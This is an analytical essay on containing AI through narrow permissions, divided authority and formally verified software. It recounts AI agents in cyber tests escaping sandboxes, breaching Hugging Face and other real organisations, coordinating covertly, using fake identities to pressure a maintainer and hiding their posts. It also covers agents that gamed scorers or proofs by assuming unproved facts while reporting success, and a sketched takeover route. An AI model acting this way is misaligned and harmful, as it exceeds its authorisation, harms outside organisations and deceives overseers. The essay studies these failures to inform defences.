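Security could still restrict an AI that misuses its access, if its owners gave it less access. Suppose an AI runs a company's payroll. If it can send money to any account, it can steal everything without breaking in. If the payment system lets it pay only listed employees, up to their normal salaries, it has to change the list or the limits to pay anyone else or to pay more. With narrow permissions, the AI therefore has to break in for some kinds of misuse, and secure software can block those break-ins. The limits would be much easier to get around on insecure software.

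Owners can also divide authority among several systems. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. How well this works depends on how many systems a successful takeover requires.

Suppose each AI system has a 10% chance of being disloyal. If one system commands the whole army, there is a 10% chance that the army is under disloyal command. If ten systems each command a tenth of it, and their loyalties are independent, the chances are as follows.

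| Disloyal systems needed to seize power | Chance that at least this many are disloyal |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 65% |
| 2 of 10 | 26% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% |
| 4 of 10 | 1.3% |

Dividing the army among AI systems makes a takeover much less likely if it would require four disloyal systems, but can make one more likely if two are enough. The figures for takeovers that require two or more systems assume that all the disloyal systems would cooperate, so the danger could be lower. But Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. A government would therefore have to keep each system's share of the army small and make sure that the rest of the army could respond.

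The loyalties might not be independent either. If all ten systems were copies of one model, they might all be loyal or all be disloyal, and the chance of a takeover would return to 10% no matter how finely the government divided the army. Christiano describes this danger in his account of many automated systems failing together. Using different suppliers helps only if their models are really different, which Demski doubted when discussing rival AI companies.

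If authority is divided, a single disloyal system would have less to gain from waiting and might reveal itself while people could still contain it. But Christiano worries that if people become good at fixing minor problems, they may never get a warning serious enough to make them act on the larger danger.

Limits such as human approvals slow work down, so a company that insists on them may lose business to one that doesn't, and its managers can legally remove them. A head of state may be able to do the same. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards, but they think a leader acting alone would struggle to remove some, such as oversight by other parts of government and terms of service that an AI company enforces technically.

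Dividing authority does little to prevent Critch's scenario, in which many companies already share power and none of them rules. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the stray soon rejoins them. Similarly, if a government limited one automated company, its competitors would take over the work. Critch proposes reducing the competitive pressure on all the companies and finding ways for them to cooperate more.

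## How AI systems have broken into computers so far

Narrow permissions restrain an AI only if it can't break through them. In 2026, AI systems broke into the computers of several companies that nobody had asked them to attack. Most of the known cases began during tests of the systems' hacking ability.

### Hacking ability in tests

The UK institute AISI measures AI models' hacking ability in two main ways. In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text (the flag) by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. In a cyber range, a model has to carry out a long attack on a simulated network by itself.

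Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, did much better than earlier models on both capture-the-flag tasks and simulated network attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) found that it succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

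A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts a month later, according to the journalist Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no earlier model had completed.

AISI also estimates the length of hacking task that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long human experts would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. At the faster rate, the length grows nearly sixfold in a year instead of nearly threefold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was a single jump or the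 start of a new trend.

These ranges are easier than a well-defended real network. AISI acknowledges that the ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and that a model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. An AI trying to gain power would need to avoid notice, so a high score on a range doesn't show that it could keep the access it gained.

There is little public evidence of how AI systems perform against well-defended real networks. In June 2026 US Senator Mark Warner said that the general who leads both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of their classified systems within hours. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* explains that this was an authorised exercise. Warner's account is second-hand and omits how much access the model had at the start, so it is weak evidence of what an outside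 attacker could do.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest known break-in by AI agents happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym. In each task of this test, a model receives software with a known vulnerability and must develop a working exploit. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access, but let them download software from an internal package server.

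According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the first signs of trouble came two months earlier, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server. Other agents then began leaving one another notes on the server, using a credential OpenAI had given them all. In late June, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the server to become its administrators. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

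On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the functions the agents had exploited and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Within about two days, agents found another previously unknown flaw in the same software and used it to reach the internet.

This is a limited case of substitution. After OpenAI fixed one software flaw, the agents exploited another, so the single fix achieved little. The episode doesn't show what the agents would have done if the server had contained no such flaws.

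Once online, the agents turned to Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They used user credentials already exposed on the internet, together with flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a forensic analysis by Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that the agents also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services.

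Hugging Face noticed the attack and contained it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models on 20 July, after an alert about its own systems. Agents had gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment, with the help of a publicly known software flaw and keys left behind by earlier agents.

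Dean's forecast for AI 2027 gave OpenBrain's best model a 3% chance of taking over a whole cluster in April 2027. OpenAI's agents had administrator access to a real cluster nine months before that date. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because Dean assumed very strong security and counted only complete control.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Roughly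 95% of the agents involved ran on a very persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how an automated scorer worked, not to steal the test answers, as early press accounts had reported. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have got full marks without leaving the sandbox.

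An AI classifier sorted 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour by their main motive. It classified about 60 as trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30 as trying to find solutions or other agents' work. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

Impossible tasks pushed many agents towards cheating. According to OpenAI, no model has ever correctly answered 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%). These make up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The test's creators think that 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way. If both that estimate and OpenAI's 22% are right, models must have found the answers to some of those tasks by other means, and the test partly measures skill at cheating.

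OpenAI's agents had also attacked other targets before July. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents hijacked the wiki to use as a message board, and that OpenAI didn't disclose this for weeks. Semafor's *OpenAI implicated in another hack* (2026) dates the attack to May. The programmer Willison (2026) describes another undisclosed attack that month, on RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

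### Anthropic's models and three outside organisations

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest run was in April.

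The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises that an outside company, Irregular, had helped set up. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It obtained credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the systems were real, but it never stopped the attack for that reason. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

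Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry, believing that the registry was simulated. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It later dismissed this possibility, partly because it took the system clock's year, 2026, as evidence that the environment was staged.

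In the remaining case, an internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 other systems and broke into one company's application. This shows target switching in practice, since only one of the 9,000 systems had to be weak. The model later identified the application as unrelated to the exercise and stopped.

Anthropic's models used no advanced techniques and exploited no complex vulnerabilities. Anthropic mentions weak passwords and services that didn't require a login. The two organisations it had been able to reach by the time of the announcement had not noticed the intrusions.

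### Unauthorised actions in a British test

A few days later, AISI found a similar problem in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted exercises on two cyber ranges. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two, both in the same run, by GPT-5.6 Sol.

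Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (about 3%). These rates aren't reliable estimates of how often the models would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, so no agent had to escape containment. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. When the agent was challenged publicly, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

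AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI found no real-world harm from the incident. It also judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on people being alert.

This is better evidence about persuasion than the experiments on political opinion, because the agent was trying to get a person to do something that would give it access. But it is a single case, and the attempt failed. OpenAI's agents turned down a similar opportunity. One considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset and asked on the message board for consent. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (deceiving people to get into a system), even though both were taking part in a large cyberattack. Current models evidently don't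 treat persuasion and hacking as interchangeable, and which one they reject can vary.

### The weaknesses behind each case

The disclosures identify the weaknesses the AI systems used. The remedies in the last column are inferences from those descriptions.

| Case | Weakness | What the AI was trying to do | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents leave their sandbox | Unknown code flaws | Reach the internet to cheat on a test | Formally verified server software, or no shared server |
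| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | Exposed credentials, then code flaws | Learn how the test was scored | Cancelling the credentials; verified or better isolated data processing |
| OpenAI's agents control an internal cluster | A publicly known code flaw; leftover keys | Apparently, pass the same kind of test | Repairing the flaw; removing the keys |
| Claude Opus 4.7 enters a company | Probably weak passwords or services without a login | Complete an exercise | Stronger passwords and compulsory logins |
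| Claude Mythos 5 enters a security company | A configuration that trusted public packages, then stolen credentials | Complete an exercise | Running unknown packages in isolation |
| Anthropic's research model enters a company | Exposed credentials and a common type of code flaw | Complete an exercise | Checking the configuration; verified code |
| Mythos 5 targets an open-source project (failed) | An attempt to deceive a person | Complete an exercise | A careful human reviewer did stop it |

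Hardening could have prevented every successful break-in on this list. Formal verification would have helped most against OpenAI's agents, if the specifications had included the rules the software broke. It would have helped less in the other cases, where passwords, settings and misplaced trust caused much of the trouble.

Memory-safe languages would have made little difference in these cases. OpenAI's agents exploited one memory error at Hugging Face, but it only let them read a small amount of extra data. They ran their own code there by exploiting a logic error. A possible exception is the publicly known flaw in OpenAI's cluster, which may have been a memory error. Seven cases are too few to conclude that memory errors are unimportant in general, especially because several of the attacks started from credentials that agents happened to find.

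The right remedy is also easier to identify after a break-in. Beforehand, Hugging Face would have had to know which of its users had exposed their credentials, and OpenAI would have had to identify the dangerous functions of a server that agents needed for ordinary work. OpenAI now warns that groups of agents may find a single wrong setting in an otherwise perfectly configured environment. It recommends protecting each system in several independent ways and using AI to search continuously for gaps.

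### Finishing a task or seeking power

Many people who studied the incidents attribute them to giving a capable model a difficult task in a poorly contained environment. Anthropic considers its own cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, and saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal. *When AI doesn't know the target is real* (McKerchar, 2026), on the website of the security company Sophos, argues that the OpenAI case was mainly about containment and that long-established security basics still decide the outcome. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls what the models did "genie behavior", after the spirits in stories that grant a wish in a way nobody wanted.

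The circumstances support this reading. The developers had switched off safeguards, and mistakes in the instructions made some tasks impossible or made them seem so. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. Willison, citing the commentator Martin Alderson, adds that Hugging Face was unusually exposed because it has to run code and models from strangers. None of the agents took part in a takeover attempt by Carlsmith's definition, because none is known to have chosen its plan in order to cause a takeover.

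Mistaken belief explains some cases much better than others. Mythos 5 thought the package registry was simulated, but OpenAI's agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found that such doubts rarely changed what agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but continued with the attack. Agents very rarely considered alerting a person. A closed network would have prevented the attack, but network access doesn't explain why agents continued after recognising that they had no permission.

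The agents also sought access because it was generally useful. The classifier sorted the motives of 100 agents, tagging 66 as interested in shared infrastructure or credentials and 21 as wanting to help or empower other agents. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments for the group. In takeover scenarios, an AI gathers resources because they would help with almost any goal. Here, even the small goal of passing a test led to a modest version of that behaviour.

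One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, goes much further. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that compared with known cheating from six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The route Cotra has in mind begins inside an AI company, as in Shlegeris's story about the data centre:

- Agents set up a hidden group of copies on the company's computers and weaken the systems meant to detect it.
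- They draw newer and more capable models into the group.
- The company hands over more of its work to these models, until they control its operations and the development of later AI.
- Governments and armies come to depend on the same systems, which makes it possible to seize hard power.

Cotra expects leading models to be able to complete the first of these steps within about six months of the incident. The later steps depend partly on people voluntarily handing over work and authority, as Christiano describes, so even this scenario involves more than break-ins.

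The 50% figure is an impression rather than a measurement, and the forecast assumes another jump as large as the last one. A reader of Cotra's post doubted that "rogue agency" was the best description, since communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator can all help a system that is just trying very hard to complete its task. That may well be right about these agents, but it offers limited comfort, because an agent that wanted power could use the same passwords as one trying to raise its test score.

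Keeping access is harder than gaining it, and the agents did it badly. They crashed a server and filled another with messages, and Hugging Face locked them out within days. Cotra accepts that the agents made little effort to be sneaky, but thinks they could easily have done so if they had been trying to fool people instead of an automated scorer. No incident has tested this. The defenders' record isn't reassuring, though, because OpenAI took 12 days from the start of the July activity to discover that its agents might be behind the attack, and Hugging Face found the intrusion first.

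Both companies say the filters on commercial products would probably have blocked most of these attacks. The filters offer less protection against models that developers run internally before release, often with fewer safeguards. These internal models, which included OpenAI's research model, matter most in scenarios such as AI 2027.

Training could make such behaviour rarer or more common. In Anthropic's three cases, only the newest model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, although Anthropic cautions that this wasn't a controlled comparison. OpenAI found that, during part of its research model's training, the model increasingly probed systems outside its task, because finding a way around a broken or impossible task sometimes earned it a reward.

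## Whether formal verification can remove exploitable flaws at scale

After OpenAI repaired its package server, its agents soon found another flaw in the same software. Formal verification can rule out whole types of flaw at once, because a proof covers every possible input, including an attacker's.

Engineers verified a few small, important programs long before AI could help, but the proofs took years of expert work. AI agents can now write most of a proof. People still have to decide what to prove, and it is much easier to decide what to prove about a computer program than about a drone or a virus.

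### Proving that a copy stays inside its buffer

A buffer is an area of memory that a program sets aside for data. This function copies up to *n* items from a source into a buffer with room for *size* items:

```
copy(source, n, buffer, size):
    i = 0
    while i < n and i < size:
        buffer[i] = source[i]
        i = i + 1
```

The buffer's places are numbered from 0 to *size* − 1. The proof must show that the function never writes outside the buffer, meaning that whenever it writes to place *i*, 0 ≤ *i* < *size*.

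Tests can't establish this, because if *n* and *size* are both 32-bit numbers, there are about 18 quintillion (2⁶⁴) combinations of the two, before considering the data. A proof covers them all with a loop invariant, a fact that is true every time the computer reaches the line that begins with "while". Here the invariant is 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *size*.

1. The first time, *i* is 0 and *size* can't be negative, so the invariant is true.
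2. The computer goes on to the next line only if *i* < *size*. The invariant adds that *i* is at least 0, so the write stays inside the buffer.
3. The computer then adds 1 to *i*. Because *i* was less than *size*, it is now at most *size*, so the invariant is still true when the computer returns to "while".

The same reasoning applies on every pass, so the property holds for every input. If the programmer had left out "and i < size", the proof would have failed at step 2. A verification tool would have reported the failure, often with a counterexample such as *n* = 9 and *size* = 8, where the ninth item is written outside the buffer.

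The finished proof still allows some bad behaviour, because the specification covers only writing. If *n* is larger than the number of items in the source, the function reads past the source's end and copies whatever is there, which might be a password. The memory error that OpenAI's agents exploited at Hugging Face also let them read extra data. A function that copied nothing would also satisfy the specification. A fuller specification would require the source to hold at least *n* items and the buffer to end up with the right ones.

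### What a proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that *size* is the buffer's true size. If another part of the program passes 16 for a buffer that holds 8 items, the function can overwrite other data without contradicting its proof. Full verification of the program rules this out because it includes a proof that the calling code passes the right size.

People also have to trust the proof checker, which is usually a reasonable risk because the same short program can check many proofs.

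A faulty compiler could also introduce a flaw into verified code. Engineers usually verify the source code, but the computer runs the machine instructions that the compiler produces from it, and those could lack the comparison with *size*. Engineers can avoid this risk by verifying the compiler too, or by proving the property directly for the machine instructions.

Even then, the proof relies on a description of how the processor executes each instruction, which a real chip might not match because of a design error or tampering. And no proof can show that the specification describes what people need.

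### What engineers achieved without AI

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, so a flaw in it can give an attacker the whole computer. The best-known verified kernel is seL4, whose designers kept it very small. It has 8,700 lines of C code and about 600 lines of assembly, according to *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its proof has about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C.

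Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the total effort at about 25 person-years, including new research and tools, and thinks it could repeat the work in under 10. According to slides from NICTA (2009), the Australian research centre that hosted the project, the first C version took two weeks to write and two months to test and debug. Verifying the kernel took 12 person-years, and building the tools and mathematical libraries took another 10.

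Testing found 16 bugs. Verification then found 160 in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. The team could correct the specification because its errors showed up during the proof, but an error that doesn't block a proof can go undetected.

Other projects have verified different parts of a computer system. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the instructions it produces behave as the source code requires. The seL4 project's website quotes researchers who tested compilers on automatically generated programs. The version of CompCert under development in early 2011 was the only compiler they tested in which they found no case of wrong code, after about six years of processor time spent on CompCert.

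Firefox and Chrome both contain some cryptographic code with machine-checked proofs. Cryptography suits verification because its routines are short and have exact mathematical definitions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) mention in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* that an autonomous helicopter in HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, ran seL4, whose proofs show that untrusted components can't interfere with critical ones.

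All of these programs are small compared with a modern browser or a full operating system, which can have tens of millions of lines. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) puts the cost of designing, writing and verifying seL4 at just under $400 per line, excluding one-off tools. That was only two to three times the cost of a similar unverified kernel. At $400 per line, ten million lines would cost $4 billion. The proof would have about 230 million lines and take 11,500 person-years if scaled from the 10 person-years for a repeat of seL4, or 29,000 if scaled from the original 25.

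Money might not be the main obstacle. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) says that software defects cost the world economy trillions of dollars a year, and it attributes the rarity of verified software to the need to write proofs by hand. Few people have the skills to write them. The estimate of what verification would cost also assumes that effort grows in proportion to program size. That is probably optimistic, because large programs have more parts that can interact and most weren't designed to be verified. Ordinary software also changes constantly, and each change can break part of the proof.

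### Where verified systems still failed

In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues used code review and testing to find 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers and have to stay consistent when some of those computers fail. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results, and some made the verification itself unreliable. Jones (2017) quotes the study's abstract in a mailing-list post, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*.

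In a reply with the same title, Faria (2017) added a passage from the study by Fonseca and colleagues. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the shim layer, which is unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system and network. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no errors in the verified protocols, although they looked specifically for them.

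The proofs therefore held where they applied, and the failures came from assumptions about everything else. MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* give the example of a program that relies on an unverified operating system to send its messages. A specification can also be too weak. The specification for IronFleet, one of the three systems, didn't guarantee that it would carry out each request exactly once. A payment system with such a specification could meet it and still charge a customer twice.

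Similar errors appeared in security software that AI agents wrote and verified in 2026. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an agent's implementation of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The agent swapped two pieces of data in the formula for the encryption keys. The code still passed every proof, because the specification covered crashes and memory errors but not the formula. Even the opening exchange with another computer seemed to work. Philipp discovered the error when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, an independent implementation of the protocol.

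In another case, an agent wrote an encryption routine that was correct for the smallest security setting but wrong for the larger ones. Tests with published examples exposed the mistake. Philipp also warns that a program can compute the right answer and still reveal a secret key through the time it takes, which an ordinary proof of correctness doesn't cover, so he tested timing separately.

An attacker facing a verified program would look for weaknesses in these places. This is a smaller version of substitution, because the attacker switches from the verified code to the unverified code beside it. Verification still helps if the remaining unverified code is much smaller than the original program, since defenders then have less to test and watch.

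### How much AI has reduced the work

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could write verified programs from scratch. In vericoding, the AI receives a formal specification and has to produce both the code and a proof that the code meets it. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. A task counted as solved if at least one of nine AI models solved it, usually within five attempts.

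| Language | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

The models wrote code easily but had trouble with the proofs. They did best in Dafny, which finds many proof steps automatically. On an older test, where models were given the code and only had to fill in the missing parts of the proof, the success rate rose from 68% in mid-2024 to 96% about a year later.

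These results provide little evidence about large programs, because most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code and longer solutions failed more often. Some tasks were also easier than they should have been. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

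Tests on real systems were harder. Zhang and colleagues trained a model small enough to run on local computers and gave it 660 theorems from the seL4 proof. It proved 52% of them. The best earlier result was 27%, though on a different selection of 340 theorems. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) used 70 statements about the designs of 12 real systems, and the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of them (44%). A correct design doesn't guarantee correct code, so even a perfect score wouldn't mean the systems were secure.

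The strongest evidence is the verification of a complete kernel. Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. It can run on several processor cores, so programs on different cores can try to change the same data at the same time. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* points out that most benchmarks leave out this difficulty.

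The resulting theorem describes what a user can see on the screen. For example, if the user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a few listed error messages. To prove this, the agents had to rule out buffer overflows and many other errors in the kernel. The proof applies to the machine instructions, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

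| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the kernel | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Size of the proof | about 200,000 lines | about 1.6 million lines |
| Effort | about 25 person-years | 102 days for two researchers with AI agents |
| Effort scaled up to ten million lines | about 29,000 person-years | about 840 person-years |

The last figure for xv6 assumes that both researchers worked on the project every day, so it may be too high. They paid less than $3,000 for AI subscriptions and also rented computers. At the same rate per line, subscriptions for a system of ten million lines would cost about $4.5 million, compared with $4 billion at seL4's cost per line. But the $4.5 million leaves out salaries and rented computers, and a larger system might be harder to verify per line. The two projects also proved different things, so the table is only a rough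 guide to the savings.

AI also made it much easier to keep the proof up to date. The researchers moved to a new version of the kernel 26 times. A typical update took the agents 35 minutes and required two prompts from the researchers, and the hardest took about 12 hours. Nobody had designed the kernel for verification, which suggests that engineers may not always have to rewrite existing software before verifying it.

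Philipp reports similar savings. His collection of security software has 77,700 lines, nearly all written by agents, and he estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less work than verification by hand. That estimate comes from a single comparison, in which about six hours of supervision replaced six weeks of work by a junior developer. Most of the collection also has a weaker guarantee than xv6, because it is proven not to crash or misuse memory but not proven to compute the right result.

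### What people still had to do

Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote about 160,000 words of instructions for their agents. The agents were good at filling in proofs but bad at choosing concepts that would make a proof manageable. For the file system, the agents first tried to reason about blocks of data on the disk, and got stuck until the researchers told them to reason about files and directories. Several times an agent spent days adding statements without getting closer to a proof, and the researchers had to discard its work.

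The proof uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs. One of them could have let the processor run leftover instructions from an earlier program. The proof also exposed an error in the official model of the processor, which the researchers had planned to trust. In that model, one processor core could accidentally restore memory access that another core had just withdrawn. When the researchers compared their model of the whole machine with two simulators and a real circuit board, they found 35 differences. For example, they had assumed that a disk carries out requests in order, which isn't always true.

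Someone also has to judge whether the theorem means what people think it means. Nobody needs to read the 1.6 million lines of proof, but the theorem depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions, in addition to the official processor model. Only about 1,600 lines of the definitions specify what the system may do, and the rest mostly describe the machine. This saves a lot of reading, but the definitions are still more than two-thirds as long as the kernel.

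The xv6 theorem shows that a program can't corrupt the kernel, but it doesn't rule out one program learning another's secrets. An intruder might therefore still steal a password on a kernel with a complete proof.

### When the AI that writes the proof can't be trusted

Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal relied on people being able to use proofs from an AI they didn't trust. The recent projects partly support this, because a proof checker accepts only valid steps. But agents found ways to change what they had to prove.

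Philipp's agent couldn't complete some proofs for a piece of encryption software, so it told the verification tool to assume the missing facts and reported success. After he banned this, it excluded parts of the code from verification. He couldn't ban exclusions completely, because the tool can't check some code, such as the part that connects to a network. An agent working on xv6 similarly changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get around a bug it hadn't recognised.

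A different problem in the xv6 project almost went unnoticed. An agent had proved a theorem that files would survive a crash, but the theorem assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every reboot, which made it true but worthless. An agent had noted this in a long planning document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project designed around this danger. AI agents wrote 87,245 lines of Rust and 44,653 lines of mathematical proofs for programs that check the answers of automated reasoning tools. Faulty work repeatedly passed the agents' own tests. One verified checker could still print the wrong verdict because its proof did not cover the output step. Independent reviewers and tests found these errors, and the paper concludes that "only checks [the agents] cannot influence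 are evidence".

These agents were probably only trying to finish a task. But a misaligned AI that wanted to leave a way into a power grid could use the same gaps deliberately, as Demski feared in the debate about AI 2027. It could suggest a specification that failed to cover one dangerous command, even though it couldn't make a sound checker accept a false theorem. Engineers can automatically list every assumption a proof uses, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did, but no automatic list can show which rules are missing from the specification. People therefore need to write or review those rules independently of the AI that would benefit from a mistake.

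### Guarantees about software and guarantees about the world

The main critics of Tegmark and Omohundro object to extending proofs from software to human harm, not to verifying software. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (Dickson, 2024) uses the Perseverance rover as an example. Engineers verified that bugs in its Mars landing software wouldn't make the software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

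Dickson thinks proving that a DNA sequence is harmless is even less realistic. A precise prediction would require simulating a virus inside a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need detailed measurements of the body at the start, and a map of just one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

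Even a valid proof about a DNA machine wouldn't show that the real machine matched the description. Someone would have to inspect its circuits for defects and hidden changes. Dickson accepted that AI would help to find proofs, but doubted that it would solve the problems of description and measurement before becoming dangerous itself. The results of 2026 fit the first half of this forecast, since AI has made proofs much easier to produce but hasn't produced a model of the human body.

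One commenter accused Dickson of attacking an exaggerated version of the proposal. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, and that proof requires a list of forbidden sequences but no simulation of the body. This is a good reply for known diseases, but not for a new virus designed by an AI, which wouldn't be on the list. The 2023 proposal did also include proofs that new designs were safe for humans.

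Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, agrees with Dickson about biology and adds that AI models are far too large for current verification tools. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, also worries that after proving something about a model of the world, someone must still show that the model is accurate. He broadly favours using AI to build verified software, but objects to treating such software as a replacement for AI safety research, since people will still want AI for tasks that ordinary programs can't do well.

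Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to make proofs possible. No general method can decide for every program whether it is safe, but a programmer can choose a structure that makes safety easy to prove, as in the copying function that compares *i* with *size* before each write. He wants to treat physical systems the same way. He argues that physicists already have exact laws for everything in ordinary life, and that engineers have formal models and design rules based on those laws.

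Others in the discussion answered that knowing the basic laws doesn't give engineers a usable model of a complicated object. Engineers rely instead on measurements, approximations, and large safety margins for what they can't predict. Design for proof therefore works better for a lock or a chip than for a human body, which nobody designed or can replace with a simpler version.

Omohundro also said that his main aim was to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, a goal much closer to what the critics accept. Dickson himself expects verified code to be valuable in AI systems that run power plants and water treatment.

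| Guarantee | What it concerns | Can people specify it now? |
|---|---|---|
| A function never writes outside its buffer | Software | Yes |
| Nobody can log in without a valid credential | Software | Yes, but a stolen credential is also valid |
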